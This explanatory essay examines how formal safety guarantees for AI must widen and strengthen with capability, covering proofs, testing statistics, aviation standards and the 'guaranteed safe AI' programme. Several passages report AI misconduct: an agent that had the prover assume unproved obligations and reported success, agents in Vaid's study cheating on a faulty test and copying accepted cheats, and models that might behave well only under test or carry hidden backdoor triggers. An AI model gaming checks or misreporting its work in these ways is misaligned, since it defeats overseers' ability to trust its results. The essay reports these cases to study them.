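# How the scope and strength of formal safety guarantees must grow with AI capability

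## What a formal safety guarantee is

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated limits in every situation that a model of its surroundings allows. Engineers have long used such arguments for aircraft controllers and medical devices, where a rare failure can kill. Since the early 2020s, some AI researchers have wanted such guarantees for AI systems, while others doubt that the method can be extended to them. Much of the dispute is about how many situations a guarantee must cover, and how certain it must be, when a system can do more things in more places.

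### System, specification, world model, verifier

A guarantee needs three parts besides the system itself, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out for AI. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do or cause. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The verifier is the procedure or program that checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model.

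A proof about harm needs a world model, which describes what a system's outputs lead to. Without one, a verifier can check only the system's inputs and outputs. It could prove, for instance, that a medical chatbot never names a dose above a set limit, but harm happens after someone has acted on the output.

A simple example is a battery charger whose control program, each minute, either charges the battery or lets it idle. The specification is that the battery's temperature never goes above 50 degrees. The world model is that a minute of charging raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees and a minute of idling never raises it. The program charges only when the temperature is 47 degrees or lower. This example is small enough that a reader can act as the verifier and check it by hand.

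If the battery's temperature T is at most 50 degrees at some minute, it is also at most 50 a minute later. If the program charges, then T was at most 47, and the next temperature is at most 47 + 3 = 50. If the program idles, the next temperature is no higher than T, so it is still at most 50. A battery that starts at or below 50 degrees is therefore within the limit after one minute, after two, and after every later minute. This is a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so it holds at every step.

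The rule cannot be any looser, because a minute of charging that starts at 48 degrees might end at 51. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) treats such problems as a game between the controller and the environment, which the controller wins if it can keep the game in safe states forever. In those terms, the 47-degree rule is "maximally permissive", meaning that it allows every move guaranteed to keep the battery safe and no others. But the rule does not guarantee that the battery will ever charge. The model does not require idling to cool the battery, so a battery that starts at 50 degrees might stay there and never charge, which would still satisfy the specification.

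### Sound and complete

Real systems are too large to check by hand, so a program called a verifier does it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a case safe that is unsafe under the stated assumptions, and complete if it can confirm every case that is safe.

Suppose a verifier saves work by rounding the temperature rise per minute of charging up to 5 degrees. It would accept a 45-degree rule but reject the 47-degree rule, which is safe, because 47 + 5 is 52, above the limit. This verifier is sound but incomplete, and its mistakes slow charging without damaging batteries. A verifier that rounded the rise down to 2 degrees would be complete, because it would accept every safe rule, including the 47-degree one. But it would be unsound, because it would also accept a 48-degree rule that can take the battery to 51. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) treats unsoundness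 as more worrying than incompleteness and mentions that it has been found in well-established tools.

Safety engineers usually give up some completeness to keep soundness. Their standard method is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows everything that can really happen and possibly more, so that a proof about the model also holds for reality. The 3-degree figure is already an over-approximation. A real minute of charging may add 1.2 degrees in January and 2.8 in August, and the model covers both because it sets only an upper limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human beings, whom nobody can model accurately, in the same way. The model would allow any behaviour within some set, and the proof would show that the limit holds for every behaviour in that set. Over-approximation makes a system more cautious. For example, engineers who allowed for a rise of 20 degrees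 a minute would have to stop charging at 30 degrees.

### Scope and strength

The scope of a guarantee is the range of situations, actions, users and time it covers. Its strength is how firmly it excludes failure. Scope and strength vary separately. The battery proof is very strong, but its scope is narrow in everything except time, which is unlimited. It covers one charger and two actions, with no sun on the casing and nobody drawing power. A manufacturer who has watched ten thousand chargers through a summer has weaker support for a much wider claim, which includes chargers standing in the sun.

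Three grades of strength are enough for most purposes, though Dalrymple and colleagues divide the range into eleven numbered levels. The lowest grade is a test result, which means someone ran the system in some situations and saw no failure. Strictly, that result holds only for those situations.

The middle grade is a bound on the probability of failure. Randomly chosen tests can support such a bound. If testers start the charger from 300 randomly drawn temperatures and it never overheats, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of starts drawn in the same way lead to overheating. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without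 a failure, and 95% confidence would require about three million miles without one. The inference also stops holding if the roads change, for instance if other drivers get used to automated cars and drive more aggressively around them. A bound can instead be calculated from a probabilistic model, and then it is as rigorous as any proof, relative to that model.

A proof in the full sense rules out failure in every case the model allows. The only fact the battery argument uses about the temperature T is that T is at most 50. Its conclusion therefore holds for 12 degrees, for 46.99, and for every other value within that limit, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a tester would need a separate run for each.

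How much this matters in practice depends on how good the tests were. *FCP* (2026), a study of how to check programs that language models write, tried to prove 1,535 requirements for all inputs after they had passed large-scale testing. It proved 1,517, proved 11 up to a fixed number of calls, and found 7 that were false, so the tests had been right about nearly everything. Four of the seven false requirements concerned a program that hides the digits of card numbers. The program failed on strings missing from its 131,613 test calls, such as a number that began with a carriage return. The 11 partial proofs covered only the first 10 calls, and four of them turned out to be misleading because the requirements failed on later calls, one as late as call 4,155.

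### The fan fails

Suppose the charger's fan breaks, so a minute of charging adds 4 degrees. If the battery is at 47 degrees, the program follows its rule and charges, and the battery reaches 51.

The proof is still correct. It shows that if charging adds at most 3 degrees and idling adds none, a battery that starts at or below 50 degrees stays at or below 50. But this battery no longer meets both conditions, so the proof no longer applies to it.

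Tests could easily miss the fault too. Suppose idling holds the temperature steady, and a tester starts a battery with a broken fan at 20 degrees. The temperature rises four degrees at a time to 48, where the program stops charging, and the test passes. From 23 degrees, it rises to 47 and then to 51, and the test fails. Three in four of the whole-degree starting points below 48 pass. Still, a tester who happened to try 23 would find the fault, which rechecking the proof could never reveal, because a test runs on the real battery and needs no model of the fan.

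The engineers can, for example, widen the model to allow a rise of 4 degrees and lower the threshold to 46. The same induction still works, and the guarantee then covers a dead fan, though charging stops one degree sooner. It doesn't cover a fan that blows in hot air from the charger next door.

They can also add a runtime monitor, a component that checks a working system and reacts when an assumption fails. A monitor that halts charging after any rise of more than 3 degrees would save the battery that started at 23, because its temperature reaches 27 in the first minute. It would not save a battery whose fan died at 47. To protect that battery, the monitor has to track the fan itself, which is presumably why Dalrymple and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, want monitors that take backup action predictively.

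A third response is to put a number on the assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and ε is one in 100,000, that probability is 99% over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) and 37% over 100,000 minutes (about ten weeks). These are lower bounds, since a broken fan does not always overheat a battery. But the assurance weakens as the period it covers grows, even though the proof has not changed.

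### What a proof leaves to trust

The battery failed because an assumption did not hold, and every failure of a correctly proved system must happen the same way. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* points out that any attack on a proved system must contradict at least one of its hypotheses, so attackers can look for hypotheses to violate. These hypotheses concern the specification, the model, the checker, and whether the system as built matches the design in the proof.

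A person chose the 50-degree limit, and if this type of cell begins to swell at 45, the battery can be ruined even though the proof is correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, distinguishes whether a proof follows the rules of a formal system, which a small program can check, from whether it means what people take it to mean outside that system. The newsletter Computer Things gives an example of a proof that fails the second test. A function named "inc", for increment, subtracts one but is still "provably correct" because its specification only requires it to take a whole number and return a whole number.

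Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that AI agents wrote security software and proved 49,280 obligations about it. In one component, an agent had swapped two fields used to derive an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove. The mistake surfaced when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independently written program.

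The fan concerns the model, and software proofs have a similar problem. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a proof that reaches down to its binary code. According to its developers' list of the proof's assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must work to its specification, free of tampering and within its operating conditions. A computer that overheats would fall outside the proof, as the battery did.

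A formal guarantee also depends on the program that checks the proof. People increasingly let language models write proofs, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that the model can be unreliable as long as a separate, non-AI program rejects every wrong proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small core that makes the final decision. The release notes (Lean, 2026) confirm that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. A second, independently written checker, in a version one week old, had accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by de Moura, Lean's creator. The developers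 pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

By October Lean came with four additional checkers. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. This reduces what users must trust, but the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that bugs may remain in the compiler and runtime beneath the checker. According to Computer Things, checker bugs are far rarer than any other way in which verified code goes wrong, which is probably right for proofs that people write in good faith. Their rarity is less reassuring when the proof's author is an AI agent looking for the easiest way to pass. When Philipp's agent could not prove some of its obligations, it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success.

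Finally, the real charger has to match the one described in the proof. If the thermometer reads one degree low, it will show 47 when the battery is at 48, and the battery can then reach 51 even if the fan works perfectly. Software has the same gap between a program's logical definition and the machine code that runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that returned an empty string by its definition but the entire original string once compiled. The security firm used that contradiction to derive its joke proof, without any bug in Lean's kernel.

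People who look for faults in proved software tend to find them at the edge of what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on a compression program that other agents had written and proved. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a crash in a file reader that nobody had tried to verify and a memory error in the Lean runtime, on which every Lean program depends.

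## Why more capable systems need wider and stronger guarantees

The battery charger reads one number and can do two things, so a short proof covers its whole working life. A more capable system encounters more situations, so a guarantee about it needs a wider scope. The guarantee usually has to be stronger too, because people give capable systems more important work and use them more often. A failure rate that is harmless over a thousand uses a year can mean regular disasters over a billion.

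### From five numbers to new inventions

An aircraft system can recommend a turn based on five numbers: the distance and direction of a nearby aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each number has a known range, so engineers can describe every possible input in a few lines. Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks built for this task.

A self-driving car reads camera images. Nobody can write down which combinations of millions of pixel values show a pedestrian, so nobody can state the rule "brake for pedestrians" in terms of what the car receives. Other drivers also react to what the car does. Engineers limit the problem by choosing an operational domain, the conditions under which the car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. But rain can start during a journey, so a guarantee has to cover leaving the domain as well as driving within it.

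A chatbot accepts any text on any subject, and some users try to make it misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users still got round its safety measures within a day of its release. In one respect a chatbot has less scope than a car, because it can only produce text.

An agent that works online can send messages, change files and spend money on its own, and it reads web pages that strangers may have written to mislead it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found a steady exponential increase in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 test tasks lasting eight hours or more, up from 14. Each step of a long task changes the situation for the next, so a tester who checks single steps can miss harm that builds up over the whole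 task.

A system that does AI research will meet situations that did not exist when its guarantee was written, because its job is to produce new things. For example, it may invent a training method and then use it to build another model. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that keep producing things new to an observer. Under their definition, an observer who stops learning today will always meet some later product that is harder to predict than the ones before it. They conclude that tests and guarantees go out of date as such a system develops.

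Guaranteeing something about a system does not always require predicting what the system will do. A chess player who cannot predict a program's next move can still be sure it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves. Similarly, engineers might prove that a research system can never use more than its allotted computers, whatever it invents. But they could not prove beforehand that the models it trains will be safe to release, because the models' safety depends on what the system invents.

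### One cheat among 256 agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, and a guarantee about one agent may not hold for the group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that tested this for cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

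When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, with each program labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

Some of the cheating in teams did not depend on teammates. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. But Vaid also ran comparisons that changed only the shared file. In one, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw this code still cheated.

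For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

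Most of these experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Contagion therefore varies between models, and other groups of agents may not behave this way.

The agents in the networks had the same weights as the agents working alone and differed only in their inputs. The 7% figure was accurate for agents with nobody else's code to read, but it did not predict what they would do when they saw a cheat. A proof that an agent obeys the rule whatever it reads would have held in a network of any size, because a neighbour's code is just another input.

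Even a proof of that kind would not cover every harm a group can do. Ten thousand chargers, each with a correct proof that its own battery stays below 50 degrees, can overload the local power supply if they all start at six in the evening. No charger has violated its specification, because the specifications don't cover the power supply. Sheth and colleagues describe a similar problem among agents that do not want to cause harm but whose incentives push them into situations where they each cause it. To cover such cases, engineers need a specification and a world model for the whole group.

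### Thirty billion trials

Guarantees become harder to give because of their larger scope and the failure rate they have to exclude. A short calculation gives that rate.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The probability of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. They therefore need (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

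n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the source of the 300 charger tests for a rate of 1%, and of the three million miles for a rate of one failure per million.

Now suppose the copies of an AI system together carry out 100 million consequential actions a year, meaning actions that could cause a catastrophe if they went wrong. Suppose also that people will accept at most 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, or one per century on average. Then p can be at most 0.01 divided by 100 million, or one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰). Showing this takes about 30 billion trials without a failure, which is as many actions as the system would perform in 300 years of normal use. If 10,000 copies each completed one trial a minute, day and night, the test would take nearly six years.

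A single failure would raise the number to about 47 billion if the testers changed nothing. If they repaired the fault, they would strictly have to restart the count, because the system would be different and the repair might have introduced a new fault. AI developers often replace a model within months, so they would rarely complete much of the count.

One catastrophe per century is also a generous limit for the worst harms. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is 39%, which few people would accept if the catastrophe were the end of civilisation. The effects of more actions and a stricter limit on p multiply, so if a system takes ten times as many actions and the limit on expected catastrophes becomes ten times as strict, testers need a hundred times as many trials.

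### How aviation deals with the same problem

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the 2024 guidance on aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ties the permitted probability of a failure to the failure's severity. The test times below follow from the 3/p rule and assume one copy running without a break.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
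|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | 34 years |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 340,000 years |

A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ per action is not necessarily stricter than one of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a type of aircraft flies ten million hours a year, the aviation limit for one kind of catastrophic failure also comes to 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. The AI system in the example therefore has to meet a standard that regulators already apply.

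Two papers from 1993 explained why testing cannot show that software meets this standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for a failure is 1.14 million years, which falls to 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

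They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. The requirement was about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Each bug tends to take longer to find than the one before because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early.

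The second paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), gives a simple rule for predicting reliability from failure-free operation. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier reason to trust it, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an observer to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing, that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million more, they must have been nearly that confident before testing began.

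A good record with earlier products does not justify that belief. If a company's method has succeeded in all of its n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is about 92%, which leaves a chance of failure of about 8%, far above one in a billion. Even this estimate holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with abilities that its predecessors lacked.

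To approve an aircraft, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. For complex systems, it relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. DO-178, the aviation software standard, has five levels of rigour, often called design assurance levels. They range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software that cannot affect safety.

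IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out a similar scheme for factories, railways and power plants. It has four safety integrity levels, and safety functions at higher levels must reduce risk by a larger factor. IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person every ten years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, which is within level 1, would cut it to one death every 800 years. Level 4 covers factors from 10,000 to 100,000. For systems that operate continuously, the table in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* equates level 4 with between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not accept claims of fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for such systems.

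These levels make engineers more careful, but they do not show what failure rate the software achieves. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, while another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 20-year retrospective, that users of the standard still disagreed about what reliability they could claim for following it. Meanwhile, the requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for an earlier system at the Sizewell B plant.

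Faster computers have helped by letting engineers run very large numbers of simulated tests. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. This is a serious problem when testing AI systems. A program can mark 30 billion calculations, but a person or an AI model would have to judge whether 30 billion pieces of advice, emails or research plans were harmful, and an AI model used for this would need an extremely low error rate.

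### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/p rule, like the million-mile driving test, holds only while conditions stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If users give a chatbot new kinds of work next year, this year's record supports a claim only about the earlier kinds.

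Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for the worst input. Random testing can bound how often a system fails on average, but security depends on whether an attacker can find any failure at all. Suppose one prompt makes a model do something catastrophic, and a random test has a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting it. Thirty billion random tests would miss it 97% of the time, and the testers would correctly report a tiny failure rate. An attacker who finds the prompt can then trigger the failure every time and publish the prompt for others to use.

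Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a model might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. More tests of the same kind would then produce more passing results without making the system safer.

### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers measured how far current models are from perfect consistency (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

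The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter measure, consistency. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by less than seven points on a single try and by 29 points on consistency.

An error rate of 2.2% is 220 million times higher than 10⁻¹⁰. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because miscounting mugs is not a catastrophe and the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly. Still, a system with this error rate could meet the limit in the example only if fewer than one in 220 million of its errors led to a catastrophe. That fraction depends mostly on what the system controls and who checks its work.

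The scores also show that the trials were not independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a separate 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because it tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. A tester therefore learns much less from repeating a question than from asking a new one, and 30 billion runs of 544 questions would still test only 544 situations.

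Success on one question is also weak evidence about similar ones. In most of the question families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it had failures on exactly one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. An engineer who has tested a bridge with a ten-tonne lorry can be confident that it will hold a nine-tonne one. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that software engineers cannot reason this way, because a small change in a program's input can completely change its output. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this applies to language models too.

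Different models often fail on the same question, which matters for plans to have one AI system check another. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same variant. Two checkers that each miss one danger in 100,000 would together miss only one in ten billion if their errors were independent. If instead all the errors fell on a difficult 0.1% of cases, where each checker failed 1% of the time, each would still miss one in 100,000 overall, but both would miss the same danger once in ten million cases, a thousand times more often. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written versions of a program side by side.

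### What lowers the requirement

More capable systems need stronger guarantees as a rough rule, but capability varies by task. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon was consistent on 97.5% of mathematical and algorithmic families but only 69.9% of visual ones, even though people found the visual questions easiest. A model can therefore be superhuman at proofs and unreliable at reading a dial, and the guarantee it needs depends on which task it is given. A chess program that can beat every human player needs almost no guarantee, because its moves have no consequences outside the game.

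Greater capability can also make a system safer, since a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the total risk may still rise if people use it more. If a new model fails a tenth as often per use and people use it a hundred times as much, there will be ten times as many failures.

The permitted failure rate depends on how many consequential actions the system takes and what fraction of its failures cause harm, and operators can reduce both. If they limit the AI system in the example to one million consequential actions a year instead of 100 million, the permitted rate rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸. If they also ensure that people can undo 99 out of 100 harmful actions before any damage is done, it rises to 10⁻⁶. The test then takes three million trials instead of 30 billion, which is feasible for many tasks.

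Safety engineers already work this way. Under IEC 61508, the integrity level of a safety function depends on what other protective measures exist, and HSE recommends simple backups based on a different technology, such as relief valves. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot show the safety level that avionics requires, but asks whether the software itself has to reach it. How dependable a system must be also depends on how well people do the same task. Littlewood and Strigini observed that surgery by humans often goes wrong, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

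Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee at first and strengthen it as experience accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a legitimate political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the evidence supports. It suits a system whose early failures would be small, but not one whose first failure could be catastrophic.

Restrictions make a system less useful, and this loss grows with capability. An agent that must wait for a person to approve every purchase saves its owner less time, which creates constant pressure to remove the check. Some actions, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus, cannot be undone. Even when an action can be undone, someone has to notice the harm in time, which is harder when the system understands the work better than its supervisors do.

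### Whether scope and strength can rise together

A proof can exclude very rare failures without billions of trials. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that engineers should treat a proof as evidence that a system has no faults, and ask how confident they are of that. Suppose they are 99% confident that a proof covers the real system, and that if it does not, the system fails once in 100 million actions. The expected failure rate is then 1% of 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁰. Testing for a rate of 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million trials, a hundredth of the number needed to test for 10⁻¹⁰ directly. But for the system that takes 100 million actions a year, there is still a 1% chance that the proof does not cover the real system and a catastrophe happens about once a year.

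The harder question is whether proofs can be extended to systems with very wide scope. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suspects that they cannot. He defines a system's certainty C as one minus its error probability on the worst possible input. He defines its scope S as the complexity of its inputs plus the complexity of its outputs, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes them. His conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that for every sufficiently expressive AI system

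C × S ≤ k,

where k is a fixed number. A pocket calculator has high certainty and small scope, and a language model has the reverse.

The formula does not capture this idea well. By Floridi's measure, a chatbot that accepts any text could have a simpler set of inputs than a machine that accepts only a thousand random telephone numbers, because the set of all possible texts has a shorter description than the list of numbers. A huge number of inputs also doesn't rule out a proof, since programmers have proved that sorting programs work on every possible list. They could do so because a correctly sorted list can be defined in a line or two, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless answer to any question.

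Floridi recommends combining both kinds of component, with a small verified core surrounded by learned parts that handle messy inputs. His example is a self-driving car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The car can have a very strong guarantee that it will stop in time once the network detects an obstacle. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller never receives the signal to brake.

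## The view that guarantees can be proved against a model of the world

The self-driving car in Floridi's example has a proof about its brakes but none about the pedestrians its cameras miss. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs can also cover harm in the outside world, if people first describe the relevant part of that world mathematically. They call this approach "guaranteed safe AI". Its supporters include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Several of them had been working on separate plans and noticed how similar these had become at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as their co-author Ben Goldhaber recalled in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*

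### A gate in front of the power grid

In guaranteed safe AI, an AI system's outputs must pass a check before they take effect, whereas companies usually test a model and then let it act directly. Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run for the next hour. It sends its plan to a verifier, which uses a world model of the grid to work out what could happen, such as a drop in the wind that overloads a line. The specification sets the highest load each line may carry. If the verifier can prove that every line stays within its limit in every case the model allows, or that the probability of an overload is low enough, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the AI system must submit another plan or hand over to a simpler controller.

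The proof is about the plan, so the system that wrote the plan can be a neural network that nobody understands. The network can even write the proof, because a small, separate program can check it. This is the main reason to think such guarantees could keep up with AI capability. A more capable AI system may be better at persuading a human reviewer, but it cannot make a correct proof checker accept a false theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost per system to fall. A company has to repeat its tests for every new AI model, but it can reuse the world model and specification, so it has less reason to skip the check.

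A more capable system is also better at finding plans that are harmless in the world model but harmful in reality. The world model will probably have to change as AI improves, though the proof checker can stay the same.

Engineers can verify a system once for everything it might do, as in the battery proof, or check each output while the system runs. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prefer the second method for AI, because the number of possible inputs is astronomical but checking whether one answer is safe may be manageable.

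Dalrymple and colleagues define these components formally. A policy π gives the probability of each action, based on what the system has seen and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of an overload. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, for example below one in a million.

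Their definition adds that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

### Why they do not rely on tests

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with cutting the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade, and they want AI safety to make the same move from trial and error to calculation. The comparison shows the value of a good theory, but it doesn't show that one is available for AI. Bridge builders also had an easier task in one respect, because they didn't have to guard against something that searches for weaknesses in the design, as an AI system might.

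Showing high reliability takes an enormous number of trials, and Dalrymple and colleagues give reasons why even a very long test can mislead. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and cryptography can make the trigger practically impossible to find. Users also combine models in ways that no tester tried. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI* that they write programs that repeatedly call a model and feed its answers back to it, which creates far more situations than any list of test questions covers.

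Powerful AI will also change the world in which it operates. A trading system tested on last year's markets may face different markets once its competitors use similar systems. Test conditions therefore become less likely to resemble real use as AI systems become more capable.

A world model rests on assumptions, but people have to write them down, so a regulator can dispute them and a monitor can check some of them while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an advantage over other safety methods, which also depend on assumptions about the world but often leave them unstated. They still want companies to run tests, as one layer of protection among several.

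### Three scales

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of methods, and some are much more ambitious than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each of the three components by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
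| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of cause-and-effect models, checked against models made by people | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
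| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal rules in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote and people audited part by part | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
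| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Search with eventual full coverage that tries likely failures first |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on how much remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Proved upper limit, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count verifiers at levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. With these, a user can find out how much risk could remain after a finite amount of computing. At levels 6 and 7, the estimate eventually becomes correct, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. A system with only this "asymptotic" kind of guarantee still meets the definition of guaranteed safe AI.

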